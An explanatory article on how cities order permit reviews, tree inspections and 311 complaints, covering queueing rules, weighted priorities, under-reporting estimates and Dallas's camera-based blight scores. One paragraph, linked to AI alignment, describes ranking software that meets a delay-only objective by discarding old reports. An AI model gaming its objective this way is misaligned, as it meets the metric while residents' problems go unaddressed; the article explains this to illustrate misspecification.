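# How AI Ranks City Permits, Inspections and Repairs, and Who Decides What Comes First

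## What do cities put in order, and what is an objective?

Every city government has more work waiting than its staff can do at once. Staff have to review permit applications, inspect restaurants and apartment houses, repair roads, clear fallen branches, and respond to residents' complaints. A city's *capacity* is the number of cases its available staff can handle in a given time. Its *backlog* is the set of requests that have come in but that nobody has dealt with yet. While there is a backlog, a person or a rule has to determine which case comes next, and cities increasingly use software for part of that job.

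Many North American cities receive complaints through 311, a non-emergency phone line that usually has an app as well. The US telecommunications regulator reserved the number in 1996 for matters like potholes and stray animals, according to ICMA, an association of city managers, and each local government chooses whether to offer the service. San Antonio gets 12,000 to 15,000 calls a week, a city official told the television station KSAT (2026). New York's parks department, NYC Parks, received 86,146 requests about trees alone in the year to June 2025. Most of the research on how cities order this work comes from the United States, and New York appears most often, largely because it publishes so much.

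### One leaning tree

Suppose a street tree in Queens begins to lean after a storm. It has a torn limb, and its roots have lifted a slab of the sidewalk.

The person who notices a problem is usually a neighbor with a phone, so by default the city looks for problems where people complain. Software can change where it looks. San José mounts cameras on city vehicles and uses software to find road hazards in the pictures. StateScoop reported accuracy of 97% for potholes and 88% for debris. The city hopes to rely less on 311, which brings it roughly 300,000 tickets a year. The decision at this stage is what counts as a problem worth recording.

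Next the report is put on a list under a category, which sets its deadline. NYC Parks aims to take a first action within 8 days on a fallen limb and within 30 days on a root or sidewalk problem, and the Queens tree could plausibly fit either category. The difference in practice is larger than these targets suggest, because from July to October 2025 the department met its deadline for 80% of the fallen-limb reports and 27% of the root and sidewalk ones. The San Diego Parks and Recreation Department (2026) told its advisory board that its cases used to arrive under "Other" or as graffiti, dumping or encampments, and that it has since created 46 case types of its own. Where software assigns the category, it determines which list the report joins.

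After a request comes in, the city either sends an inspector or doesn't. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, studied this stage with New York's parks department and found that it receives far more requests than it can inspect. Inspectors reach most reports of hazards but few reports about roots and sidewalks. The person or system that ranks the visits therefore also determines which reports are never inspected.

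If the inspector does come, the tree gets a risk rating. NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk* bases the rating on how likely the tree or limb is to fail, how likely it is to hit people or property, and how bad the harm would be. The inspector rates each defect separately, so one tree can carry several ratings, as NYC Open Data's *Forestry Risk Assessments* (2019) explains. The result puts the work in one of four categories. The department expects to deal with extreme risks within 7 days of the inspection and high risks within 28. Moderate risks wait until resources allow, and low ones often need no work at all. Here the city is deciding the order in which crews do repairs. When it began piloting the method in 2017, an earlier version of *Managing Tree Risk* warned that some small, low-risk dead trees would stay standing longer than before.

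Finally, someone closes the case, which involves deciding what counts as finished and on which day the clock started. New York counts its 7 days from the inspection, and by that count it resolved 99% of its most urgent tree work on time from July to October 2025. A neighbor who phoned in the problem, however, has been waiting since the call. Averages can hide long waits at this stage too. San Diego Parks and Recreation Department's *Get It Done Program Update* (2026) gives a median closure time of 10 days for park cases since April 2022, but the slowest tenth took 76 days or more.

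### Rules, scores and detectors

The software and procedures that set this order are of three broad kinds, which fail in different ways.

The oldest kind is a fixed rule, such as first come, first served or a deadline for each category. Agencies can apply these rules without a computer, but they don't always follow them. Liu and Garg found that around 30% of the hazard reports New York inspected between 2019 and 2023 were inspected after a hazard reported later. The arithmetic of a simple queueing rule also favors some people over others.

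New York's tree ranking combines fixed rules with the judgment of trained inspectors. The city must publish a yearly list of algorithmic tools that help make decisions affecting the public. In the latest edition, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the parks department and the Department of Buildings both reported none. That isn't conclusive, because agencies report on themselves. A state audit raised this weakness, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

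A predicted score comes from a program that learns from past cases how likely some event is, and staff work down the list from the highest risk. New York's Fire Department has used such a program, called ALARM, since 2019 and runs it daily to schedule building inspections. It covers about 330,000 buildings. One part uses past incidents, housing characteristics and 311 data to estimate the probability that a fire will start. Another part uses the building's characteristics, past incidents and nearby felony crimes to estimate how likely a fire there is to injure or kill someone. The department combines the two into a score from one (highest risk) to nine, and among buildings with the same score, the ones with more residents go first. Much like the tree inspector, the department considers likelihood and then consequence, but a model estimates both before anyone has visited.

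The newest kind detects problems in images or sorts the text and photos that residents send. Since December 2025, New York's 311 app has suggested which type of request to file based on a photo of the problem. It doesn't rank requests, but every later step depends on its suggestion. The app also has an AI search box. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes typing "sewer backup" into it after midnight, when the smell had filled the building, and not getting the right answer. One bad search is little evidence of how often the tool fails, but it shows that errors burden the person trying to report a problem.

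Many systems mix these kinds. In Dallas, cameras on garbage trucks photograph houses and software gives the houses "blight scores", according to the OECD's *Dallas Deploys AI Cameras on Garbage Trucks for Property Surveillance* (2026). Atlanta's transportation department, ATLDOT, has extended a street-scanning program from downtown to the whole city to send repair money where need is greatest. Such systems are spreading fast. New York's agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before, although most of them don't involve queues.

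### Objectives, weights and proxies

An *objective* is the quantity that a ranking system tries to make as large or as small as possible. "Keep the average wait short" is an objective, and so is "find as many violations as possible per inspector". Most cities never write theirs down. Liu and Garg did it for New York's trees. For each category of report in each borough they compute a cost per report:

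cost = weight × (share inspected × median days waited + share never inspected × 100)

Liu and Garg multiply this by the number of reports, add up the whole city, and use a computer to search for the staffing and priorities that make the total small. In an invented case where inspectors reach 90% of hazard reports after a median of five days, the part in brackets comes to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5 days. More than two thirds of that comes from the 10% of reports that nobody inspected. The 100 is a judgment about how bad it is to ignore a report, expressed as days of waiting. Liu and Garg chose it and then checked how much their results depended on it.

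A *weight* is a number that sets how much one kind of case, place or goal counts relative to another. In the formula it stands for danger, so a heavier weight on hazards than on lifted sidewalks sends inspectors toward hazards. Liu and Garg also use a weight to balance two goals. It runs from 0, where only the gap between the best-served and worst-served boroughs matters, to 1, where only the citywide total does. Any city with a backlog is acting as if it had chosen weights like these, whether or not anyone has thought about them.

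A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what the city cares about. Before the inspector arrives, nobody knows how dangerous the Queens tree is, so the city uses the average danger of its category. New York's Civic Engagement Commission is unusually open about using a proxy. It wants to place interpreters at polling sites where registered voters speak limited English, but no dataset reliably counts those voters. It therefore ranks languages by the share of voting-age citizens with limited English. That seems a reasonable substitute, though it will be inaccurate wherever registration rates differ between language groups.

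A *service level agreement*, or SLA, is a published promise to respond to a type of request within a set time, usually for a set share of cases. Liu and Garg write it as Pr(T ≤ z) ≥ β, meaning that the response time T is at most z days with probability at least β. San Francisco and Philadelphia both aim to fix potholes within three days 90% of the time, so for them z is 3 and β is 0.9. Houston uses historical data to set each deadline at a level its departments can meet 90% of the time. This makes the promise achievable, but it also carries forward whatever priorities the departments had before.

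City staff may not work in the order that published deadlines imply. In New York, inspectors generally got to tree hazards sooner than illegal tree damage, even though the deadline was 14 days for hazards and 8 days for damage. Presumably, they knew the hazards were more dangerous.

### Speed, risk, equity and revenue

A city setting its objective has to weigh four priorities against each other. Speed is how soon the city responds to a report, and residents feel it most directly. Risk is how much harm a problem could do before the city addresses it. Equity is whether people in different neighborhoods get comparable service for comparable problems. Revenue is the money an ordering brings in or saves, through things like fees, fines and cheaper repairs.

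New York's program for planting new street trees has used several of these objectives in turn. Residents used to request a tree and wait. The queue worked so badly that the city let people skip it by donating $1,800 to a foundation connected to the parks department, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). The department has since stopped taking requests. It now plants neighborhood by neighborhood on a nine-year cycle, starting with those most vulnerable to heat, which NYC Parks calls more equitable and more efficient. That is probably true, but any order makes some people wait. Under this one, someone on a cooler block who would have requested a tree, or paid to skip the queue, may wait most of a decade.

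### When the objective is wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between a system's objective and what the city or its residents want from it. For example, the St. Louis forestry division aims to remove hazardous trees within 30 days of a validated request. It missed that goal in the second quarter of 2026 because its crews were busy clearing requests already older than 30 days, according to the City of St. Louis' *Forestry Division Data*. Residents would surely want those older requests cleared, but removing a tree after day 30 doesn't count as a success under a strict 30-day target, so the work lowered the division's score.

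Software set only to minimize delays can end up discarding old reports. If a team that can inspect 60 of every 100 reports works through them oldest first, the backlog grows and everyone who gets a visit has waited a long time. If it discards every report older than a week, it still inspects 60 in 100, and each visit comes within the week. Judged on delay alone, the second policy is far better. Liu and Garg point out that discarding old requests would be the best policy if short delays were the only goal, but that this ignores how much the discarded requests might matter. Their 100-day penalty is a partial remedy. It discourages neglecting high-weight categories, but the weight belongs to the category, so the formula can't distinguish a dangerous tree from a harmless one filed under the same heading.

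This is why researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, care about cases like these. A program that discards old tree reports has found the best available way to meet the objective it was given, and a more capable program would only find it sooner. The fault is in the objective, so testing the program against that objective will never reveal it. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, describes a closely related problem. City queues are useful for studying this problem because they are small, the objective fits on one line, and anyone can go and see whether the tree is still leaning.

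## How does a rule for ordering a queue favor some people over others?

Even when a city can't shorten its backlog, it can choose who waits longer. The effect of that choice is easiest to see in queues small enough to work out by hand.

### One inspector, two kinds of report

Suppose a city has one inspector, who can complete an average of 10 jobs a week. Each week, an average of 3 hazard reports and 6 ordinary reports come in, at random and independently of each other (a Poisson process). Most jobs are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution). The inspector finishes each job before starting the next.

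The inspector spends 30% of the time on hazards and 60% on ordinary reports, so a new report has a 0.9 chance of arriving in the middle of a job. That job will take another 0.1 weeks on average, because job lengths are exponential and the time already spent doesn't affect the expected time left. The average time until the inspector is free is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 weeks. *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture by Odoni (2006), derives the general formulas, which give these mean waits:

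| Order | Hazard reports (weeks) | Ordinary reports (weeks) | Average over all reports (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hazards first | 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.13 | 0.09 ÷ [(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.9)] = 1.29 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary first | 0.09 ÷ [(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.9)] = 2.25 | 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.225 | 0.9 |

The formula for the lower-priority group's waiting time has an extra term because its members wait for everyone already ahead of them and for every higher-priority report that comes in while they wait.

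Putting hazards first cuts their wait from more than six days to less than one, but makes each ordinary report wait nearly three days longer. Putting ordinary reports first makes hazards wait over two weeks. The average in the last column is the same under all three policies, so a city that published only that number would hide these differences.

This is an instance of a conservation law that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for queues with Poisson arrivals. Take each group's share of the inspector's time, multiply it by the group's mean wait, and add up the results. The total is the same for every order of service in the class Kleinrock defined. Here it is

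0.3 × (hazard wait) + 0.6 × (ordinary wait) = 0.81

and each row of the table satisfies it. When all jobs take equally long on average, the law means that ordering can only decide who waits.

*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists three conditions for the law: nobody sits idle while a customer waits, the order of service doesn't affect when jobs arrive or how long they take, and nobody interrupts a job. The second is doubtful for a city, because a cracked limb that waits two weeks may fall on a car, which gives the crew a bigger job and brings in more calls. Where neglect creates work like this, putting hazards first can shorten the average wait too. The law also assumes that every report eventually gets a visit, which isn't true of New York's trees.

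Adding capacity shortens the average wait, which reordering can't do. If the inspector managed 11 jobs a week instead of 10, the average wait would fall from 0.9 weeks to 0.41. Suppose instead that ordinary reports rise to 8 a week, so that 11 jobs arrive for every 10 the inspector can do. Odoni's formulas for an overloaded queue show that if hazards go first, they still wait only 0.14 weeks, about a day. The ordinary list grows by one report a week, and the average wait on it grows without limit. Throughout this time, the department could truthfully report excellent service on hazards.

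### Three permits

Jobs differ in length, so their order can change the average wait. Suppose a plan reviewer has three permit applications, two simple ones that need one day each and a complex one that needs eight.

A reviewer has two simple permit applications that take one day each and a complex one that takes eight. If the reviewer does the simple ones first, the permits are finished on days 1, 2 and 10, a mean of 4.3 days. If the complex one goes first, they are finished on days 8, 9 and 10, a mean of 9 days. Both orders take ten days of work, but putting the complex application first gets that applicant a permit two days sooner and makes each simple applicant wait eight days longer.

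Kleinrock's quantity, the sum of each permit's length multiplied by the days it waits before the reviewer starts on it, is 17 in both orders. The mean changes only because it gives every permit equal weight, whether the permit needs eight days or one. An office that wants a better average therefore has a reason to favor easy cases. In a real office, new simple applications keep arriving, and under a strict shortest-first rule each of them would go ahead of the complex one.

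To put a complex permit ahead of quicker ones, the office has to say how much more the complex permit matters. The standard way to use such a weight is the *c-mu rule*, which divides the weight on each day a job waits (c) by the job's length and puts the jobs with the highest results first. Mu (μ) is the rate of work, or one divided by the job's length. To see why the rule works, suppose two neighboring jobs in the list trade places. The job that moves back waits longer by the length of the other job, and the job that moves forward waits less by the length of the first. The swap lowers the total weighted wait exactly when the job moving forward has the higher weight per day of work. Once no swap lowers it further, the list is in c-mu order.

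If each simple permit has a weight of 1 and the complex one has a weight of w, the simple permits score 1 and the complex one scores w/8, so the complex permit moves ahead when w exceeds 8. The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 10w with the simple permits first and 8w + 9 + 10 with the complex one first, and the two are equal at w = 8.

A weight above 8 can be reasonable. Suppose the complex application is for a building with 40 apartments and the simple ones are for two backyard decks. If the office counts permits, all three applications have equal weight and the decks go first, but if it counts households, the apartment building has a weight of 40 and goes first. Someone has to decide what counts as one case, and many offices have probably decided it by accident because their software has one row per application.

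Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits the rule to Smith for a fixed list of jobs and to Cox and Smith, in 1961, for jobs that keep arriving. The reviewer doesn't need to know exactly how long each job will take. According to *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), ranking a fixed list by average length still gives the lowest expected total when actual lengths are random.

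### What the c-mu rule leaves out

Jobs in the inspector's queue all have the same average length, so the c-mu rule puts the kind of report whose delay the city considers worse first, however small the difference. If the city decides that a day's delay on a hazard is 1% worse than a day's delay on an ordinary report, the rule puts every hazard ahead of every ordinary report. It would produce the same queue if the delay were 100 times as bad. With the 1% difference, the weighted total delay is about 0.3% lower than under first come, first served, and ordinary reports wait 43% longer.

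The rule behaves this way because it assumes that each day of waiting does as much harm as the last. For most city problems that seems wrong, as a tenth day without heat is worse than the first. In *Assigning Priorities (or Not) in Service Systems with Nonlinear Waiting Costs*, Ouyang, Argon and Ziya (2021) found that when harm grows with the square of the wait, fixed priorities can be worse than no priorities at all if the system is busy, job lengths vary a lot and the types of customer aren't very different. This can happen in the inspector's queue, where, under the same assumption, a hazard has to count for about 2.3 ordinary reports before putting hazards first works better than first come, first served. Below that, the harm from very long waits at the back of the ordinary list outweighs the benefit of reaching hazards sooner.

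Van Mieghem's remedy, the generalized c-mu rule, raises a case's priority as it ages. The rule uses the cost of another day's wait for the oldest case in each category, so an ordinary report that has waited long enough moves ahead of a newly reported hazard. Van Mieghem showed that the rule is close to the best possible when a system runs near full capacity, as many city departments do. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) reports that, in general, the best policy for costs that change over time is still unknown.

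Software that assigns the category will sometimes get it wrong. For a very busy system, *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) keeps the same form of rule but averages the cost of delay over the kinds of job that actually end up under each label. For instance, if one in ten reports labeled "ordinary" is a hazard that is 20 times as costly to delay, the label should carry a weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. A weight of 1 would be right only if no hazards were labeled "ordinary".

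### One list under four objectives

The same arithmetic works for any objective, because the city can replace c with any measure it chooses. The following list has four invented jobs for one small office, with danger scored on an arbitrary scale.

| Job | Arrived | Days of work | Danger while it waits | Usual wait in that neighborhood | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment building plans | 1st | 8 | 0 | 4 days | $16,000 |
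| Broken sidewalk | 2nd | 3 | 6 | 45 days | $0 |
| Deck permit | 3rd | 1 | 1 | 4 days | $300 |
| Cracked balcony | 4th | 2 | 10 | 12 days | $100 |

To prioritize speed, the office gives every job a weight of 1. To prioritize risk, it uses the job's danger score as the weight. For equity it uses the neighborhood's usual wait, and for revenue it uses the fee. In each case the office divides the weight by the days of work the job needs and starts with the job that has the highest result.

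| Objective | Order of work | Mean finishing day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Deck, balcony, sidewalk, apartments | 6 |
| Risk | Balcony, sidewalk, deck, apartments | 6.75 |
| Equity | Sidewalk, balcony, deck, apartments | 7 |
| Revenue | Apartments, deck, balcony, sidewalk | 10.5 |
| None (order of arrival) | Apartments, sidewalk, deck, balcony | 11.25 |

Each of the four objectives puts a different job first. The person who reported the sidewalk waits until day 3 for the work to be finished under equity and until day 14 under revenue. Ordering by risk or equity slows the work surprisingly little here because the dangerous and neglected jobs happen to be short. With a different list of jobs, the delay could be much greater.

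The apartments come last under three of the four objectives, partly because they have a zero in the danger column. The zero reflects that nobody can get hurt in a building that doesn't exist yet. The people who would live there are also waiting, but the list has no column for them. A city could define equity in other ways, such as Liu and Garg's gap between boroughs.

### The case for first come, first served

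In the last row of the table, the cracked balcony, the most dangerous job, waits until day 14 because somebody reported it last. First come, first served is the right order under Van Mieghem's rule only if all jobs take equally long, all are equally bad to delay, and each day of waiting does more harm than the one before. A city that uses it for every job is acting as if all three conditions held, though people often think of it as a neutral default.

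Still, one advantage of first come, first served is that it makes waits more equal. When the order ignores the type of job, the mean wait is the same whether the inspector takes the oldest report, the newest or one at random. In the inspector's queue the mean is 0.9 weeks, but the standard deviation, which measures how far individual waits fall from the mean, is about 1 week with oldest first and over 4 weeks with newest first. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, a philosophical defense of the practice, cite a 1962 proof by the mathematician J.F.C. Kingman that serving people in order of arrival gives the most equal waits of any order that doesn't waste capacity.

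First come, first served also requires very little information. The office doesn't have to estimate danger, length or need, and it can start work when the first case arrives. John and Millum argue that this makes it a good default where cases are roughly alike, or where telling them apart would not be worth the effort.

Discretion over the order of a queue also allows favoritism. In Honolulu, a plans examiner in the permitting department took at least $28,400 in bribes from an architect to move applications ahead of others, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Hawaii, in *Department of Planning and Permitting Examiner Sentenced to Ten Months in Prison*. Prosecutors charged six people in connection with bribery at the department, and all six pleaded guilty. A strict first-come, first-served queue doesn't make bribery impossible, but anyone who compares the dates can see when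 an application has jumped ahead. An examiner who has discretion over the order can find a reason to justify the jump.

San Francisco law requires the city's building, planning and public works departments to process permit material in the order received unless a written finding justifies doing otherwise, and it treats intentional favoritism as official misconduct. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Permit Processing Code of Conduct* (2005) describes the purpose as fair and equitable review. An order from the San Francisco Department of Public Works still leaves room for "priority, necessity, efficiency, and practical feasibility". That seems a sensible compromise, because the city can depart from the queue but has to give a written reason.

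People also care about order for its own sake. Larson (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, argued that attitudes to a queue may depend less on the wait than on other things, and that customers can become infuriated when someone who came later goes first, which Larson calls social injustice. Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, studied incentives by modeling a planner who rations something scarce and needs people to join the line and stay in it. Under a mild condition, serving them in order of arrival was part of the best design. That result matters more for a housing list than for a pothole, which still needs repair if a resident gives up waiting.

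John and Millum observe that a shopper with two items who cuts in front of a full cart makes people angry, even though it saves time overall, while the same shopper in an express lane bothers nobody. They conclude that waiting longer doesn't by itself give anyone a stronger claim, but that people are obliged to each other to follow the rules of a reasonably just queue once it exists. A city that has announced a rule has a similar obligation to keep to it. On this view, a city may set up a fast lane for simple permits or dangerous balconies, provided it announces the lane beforehand. American law has many queues with stated exceptions. Perry and Zarsky, in *Queues in Law*, cite the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required companies to send messages in the order received, except that government dispatches went first.

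In queueing theory, Van Mieghem proved that when cases in a category look alike and each further day of delay does more harm than the last, the best order within the category is first come, first served. So a city can rank its categories by danger or need and then handle cases by date within each one. Most of the argument is then about how the city draws the categories.

Ordering a queue by date has two weaknesses that no ordering of categories removes. First, somebody has to choose which date counts, as with New York's tree repairs. For a permit, it could be the day the applicant filed or the day the file was complete, and using the completion date favors applicants who can pay a professional to get the paperwork right. Second, some people join the queue sooner than others. John and Millum accept that wealthier and better-connected people often get onto waiting lists earlier, and they suggest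 extra help for those who don't, but a city can give that help only to people it knows are waiting.

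## Whose problems get into the queue?

A city can't rank a problem it doesn't know about. Every ranking in the previous section started from a list, so a cracked balcony that nobody has reported is left out, however heavily the city weighs danger. Complaints and cameras bring in different problems from different people, so choosing between them partly determines the order before any ranking rule applies.

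### Few reports or few problems

Suppose that in one year storms damage 30 trees in one neighborhood and 100 in another, and residents of each report 30. The city's records will look the same for both, so a manager who relies on them will give each neighborhood the same number of inspectors, and a program that learns from them will predict equal damage next year.

*Under-reporting* is the gap between the problems that exist in a place and those its residents report. It is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the problems, which is also why cities have complaint lines. Criminologists have a similar difficulty with arrest records, which depend both on where crime happens and on where the police look.

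Researchers have often taken one of two approaches to comparing how readily residents report problems. Some assume that problems are equally common everywhere, so they attribute every difference in reports to differences in how residents report. Others find outside data on where the problems are. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, combined 311 reports from Kansas City, Missouri, with a survey of residents, records of code violations and assessments of street conditions. They found that low-income and minority neighborhoods had greater need but were less likely to report bad streets and nuisances, and that residents there gave priority to more serious problems. The second approach requires good outside data for every kind of problem a city wants to study, and cities rarely have that for something as specific as a rotten limb on a medium-sized tree.

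### What a second phone call reveals

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measure under-reporting without outside data, using records from New York's parks department, where Bhandaram worked. They prove that data with only one report per problem can't be used to separate the number of problems from people's readiness to report them. But cities usually log repeat reports too. Once one person has reported a damaged tree, the city knows about the damage, so how quickly other people report the same tree shows how readily people in that place report trees.

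The model treats reports about one problem as a Poisson process, like the arrivals in the inspector's queue, with an average rate of λ (lambda) per day. The average time from the start of the problem to the first report is then 1/λ days. To estimate λ, add up the repeat reports for all the problems of one type and divide by the total number of days during which people could have made them. Here is how that works for two invented neighborhoods with the same number of reported trees:

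| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Trees reported at least once | 30 | 30 |
| Days each tree stayed open after its first report | 10 | 10 |
| Repeat reports in those 300 days | 60 | 15 |
| Estimated rate per tree (λ) | 0.2 a day | 0.05 a day |
| Average delay before the first report (1/λ) | 5 days | 20 days |

The count has to leave out first reports, because every tree in the data has one by definition. Including them would raise the rate to 0.3 a day in Northside and 0.15 in Southside, so Southside would appear to report half as often as Northside instead of a quarter as often.

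When to stop counting also matters. If the count for each tree stopped just before the second report, it would always be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is sound as long as the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received. The method therefore works even though cities inspect sooner when many people call. For New York, they stopped counting at the inspection or repair, or after 100 days if neither had happened. They also removed repeat calls from the same person, since these are little evidence of how often others on the street report problems.

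With one more assumption, the rates give a rough idea of how many problems the city never hears about. Suppose damage in the invented neighborhoods stays visible for 20 days before a neighbor clears it away. The chance that nobody reports it is e^(−20λ), which is about 2% in Northside and 37% in Southside. If each neighborhood reported 30 damaged trees, the actual totals would be about 31 in Northside and 47 in Southside.

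### Who reports sooner

Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports about New York's street trees, drawn from the 223,416 requests the parks department received between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They applied it as well to more than 900,000 reports to Chicago's transportation and water departments. In New York, people report a hazard at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal tree damage. They are slowest to report trouble with roots, sewers and sidewalks, which is often underground. For trees of average size, the model implies these average delays before anybody contacts the city:

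| Type of problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

In the first section's example of the leaning tree in Queens, the sidewalk slab could have been lifted for seven months before the parks department's 30-day target period began.

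The ratios in this table are more reliable than the delays in days. Far more trees drew no repeat calls than a simple Poisson process would produce, so Liu and colleagues added a component to their model for these cases, which covers about 66% of incidents. They calculated the delays from the reporting rate for the remaining incidents. When they left the component out, the differences between categories and places were similar.

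The gaps are wider between smaller areas. People in downtown Manhattan report problems at about three times the rate of people in parts of Queens, after the model accounts for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the inspector's risk rating. The estimates also agree with evidence from outside the complaint system. Liu and colleagues checked them against storm damage, whose approximate time is known, and found that places with higher voter turnout tend to report faster.

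Income, education and race are all correlated with reporting speed in New York. A neighborhood whose share of white residents is one standard deviation above average reports about 6% faster, and the figures for income and college degrees are 5% and 4%. Neighborhoods with more Black residents report about 4% more slowly. These differences are small compared with a threefold gap. Population density makes a larger difference, at 8%, because more people walk past each tree. Much of the difference between places therefore has some other cause, and a city that corrected only for income or race would miss it. Liu and colleagues don't claim that any of these characteristics causes the difference, because the characteristics overlap so much.

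The pattern varies somewhat between cities and types of problem. In Chicago, as in New York, residents report problems faster in denser areas and more slowly in areas with more Black residents, but some of the other links change. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of storm flooding in New York with a different technique, based on the fact that floods affect neighboring places together. If an area has no reports but is surrounded by reports of flooding, it has probably flooded too. They too found more reporting in areas with more white residents. But they found more reporting where more people own their homes, while Liu and colleagues found more where more people rent. This is probably because a flood damages the owner's house, whereas a tree on the sidewalk belongs to the city and anyone who passes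 can report it. If so, a city can't calculate one "reporting score" for each neighborhood and apply it to every kind of request.

The number of reported problems per tree can be a badly misleading guide to which neighborhoods under-report. Liu and colleagues compared this measure with their own reporting rates and found a slightly negative relationship, so places with more reported problems per tree were, if anything, a little slower to report each one.

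The repeat-report method works only if the city logs duplicates and people report independently of one another. It suits potholes and fallen trees, but not bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people affected probably know each other and may agree that one of them will call.

### When the clock starts

Most published response times are measured from the report or later. Liu and colleagues measure from when the problem begins, adding the estimated delay before the report to the waits for inspection and repair. Among trees given the highest priority for repair, the typical case took up to 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. On average, crews in Manhattan had already dealt with a dangerous tree before anyone in another borough would have reported a similar one.

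This is compatible with the parks department's 99% on-time figure for urgent work, which starts at the inspection and covers a later year. But a city could meet every deadline in every borough and still leave dangerous trees standing much longer in some than in others. Research that begins with the request also misses the time before it. *Do Advanced Information Technologies Produce Equitable Government Responses in Coproduction* (Clark and colleagues, 2020) examined government responses to 311 requests in 15 US cities. Even perfectly equal responses wouldn't show how long people had put up with a problem before anyone reported it.

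Measuring the total delay also shows that slow reporting isn't always the main problem. In the Bronx, people report dangerous trees fairly quickly but the city is slow to resolve them, so advertising 311 would do little there. Liu and colleagues estimate that if inspection and repair each took one day in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island, total delays in those boroughs would fall to about Brooklyn's level. Matching Manhattan would require people to report sooner, or inspectors to go out without waiting for a report.

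They suggest three changes, which the parks department was considering when they wrote. The department could rank reports of the same type by when the problem probably began, put more staff in places that report slowly, or send inspectors there without waiting for reports. Suppose a Manhattan resident reports a hazard on Monday morning and a Queens resident reports a similar one on Tuesday morning. Going by the delays in the table, the Manhattan hazard probably began on Saturday and the Queens one on Friday. Ranking by when the hazards probably began would move the Queens one ahead of the Manhattan one.

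One objection is that the estimate is an average for a type of tree in a borough, and the tree in Queens may have cracked an hour before the call. Another is that people who follow the queue by date would see a later caller go ahead of them because of an address. The department could announce the rule beforehand, as John and Millum suggest for fast lanes, but residents may not accept "your neighborhood calls quickly" as a reason for waiting.

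The other objection is that, as with Van Mieghem's rule, the days already gone make a tree more urgent only if the danger grows with time, as it does with a slowly splitting limb. Otherwise, the earlier start should count only if the city values more equal total waits for the sake of equality. Most people who find the 2-day and 14-day figures shocking probably care about equality, and a city can reasonably adopt that goal. But it should say so, because risk alone doesn't justify the adjustment.

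The parks department also moves a problem up the list when more people report it. Places where people report readily therefore benefit twice, because the city hears about their problems sooner and then gets more calls about them. Some of this advantage is fair, since a limb over a busy sidewalk draws more calls and endangers more people. The rest comes from differences in who calls the city, and a raw count of calls doesn't separate the two.

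### Getting through to 311

Whether people report a problem depends partly on how hard it is to report. New York changed the process in 2026 with the AI search box in its 311 app, which gave Donnelly the wrong answer about a sewer backup. Residents' words for problems often don't match the city's categories, so someone looking at a lifted sidewalk slab may not think to file it under trees. A search that matches ordinary words to the right form could help the people who know the system least. If it sends them to the wrong page, some will give up before filing, leaving no request in the queue for anyone to notice later.

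To find out which effect is bigger, the city could compare repeat-report rates in each neighborhood before and after the change. It couldn't rely on complaint totals, because a stormy month also raises them. The comparison would work for trees and potholes, but not for a sewer backup inside one building, where the neighbors are likely to talk to each other before reporting it.

### Dallas puts cameras on its trucks

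A city can look for problems itself instead of relying on residents to call. In December 2025, the Dallas city council approved a three-year contract with the company City Detect, at an estimated $2,556,000. *Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology* (Christian and Gillespie, 2025) describes the plan and was presented to the council's finance committee the day before the vote. Christian runs code compliance, the department that enforces rules on property upkeep, and Gillespie runs sanitation. The city would mount two cameras on each of 50 trucks that collect brush and bulky trash. The cameras would take still photos from the street as the trucks drove their usual routes, covering every parcel of land in the city about once a month. Software would search the photos for high grass, trash, tires, graffiti, illegal dumping, boarded windows and collapsing structures.

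The city's argument was mostly about staff time. According to City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025), inspectors could concentrate on the places that matter most "instead of spending time driving around to look for issues". Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, from a Harvard program on city government, makes a broader case that finding problems earlier leads to better property conditions at a lower enforcement cost. That seems right for an overgrown lawn, which takes an hour to mow in May and much longer in August, but it is less clear for a failing roof, whose owner may have known about the problem for years and lacked the money to fix it.

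The software gives each property it flags a "blight score" from 1 (mildest) to 4. City staff use the scores to decide which photos to review and whom to notify. At an August 2025 council briefing, officials discussed focusing staff on properties that scored 3 or 4 and perhaps sending educational notices to those that scored 1 or 2, according to Popular AI's *Dallas AI blight score* (2026). TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* describes one owner who got a 2 for the paint on a chimney and called the rating too severe.

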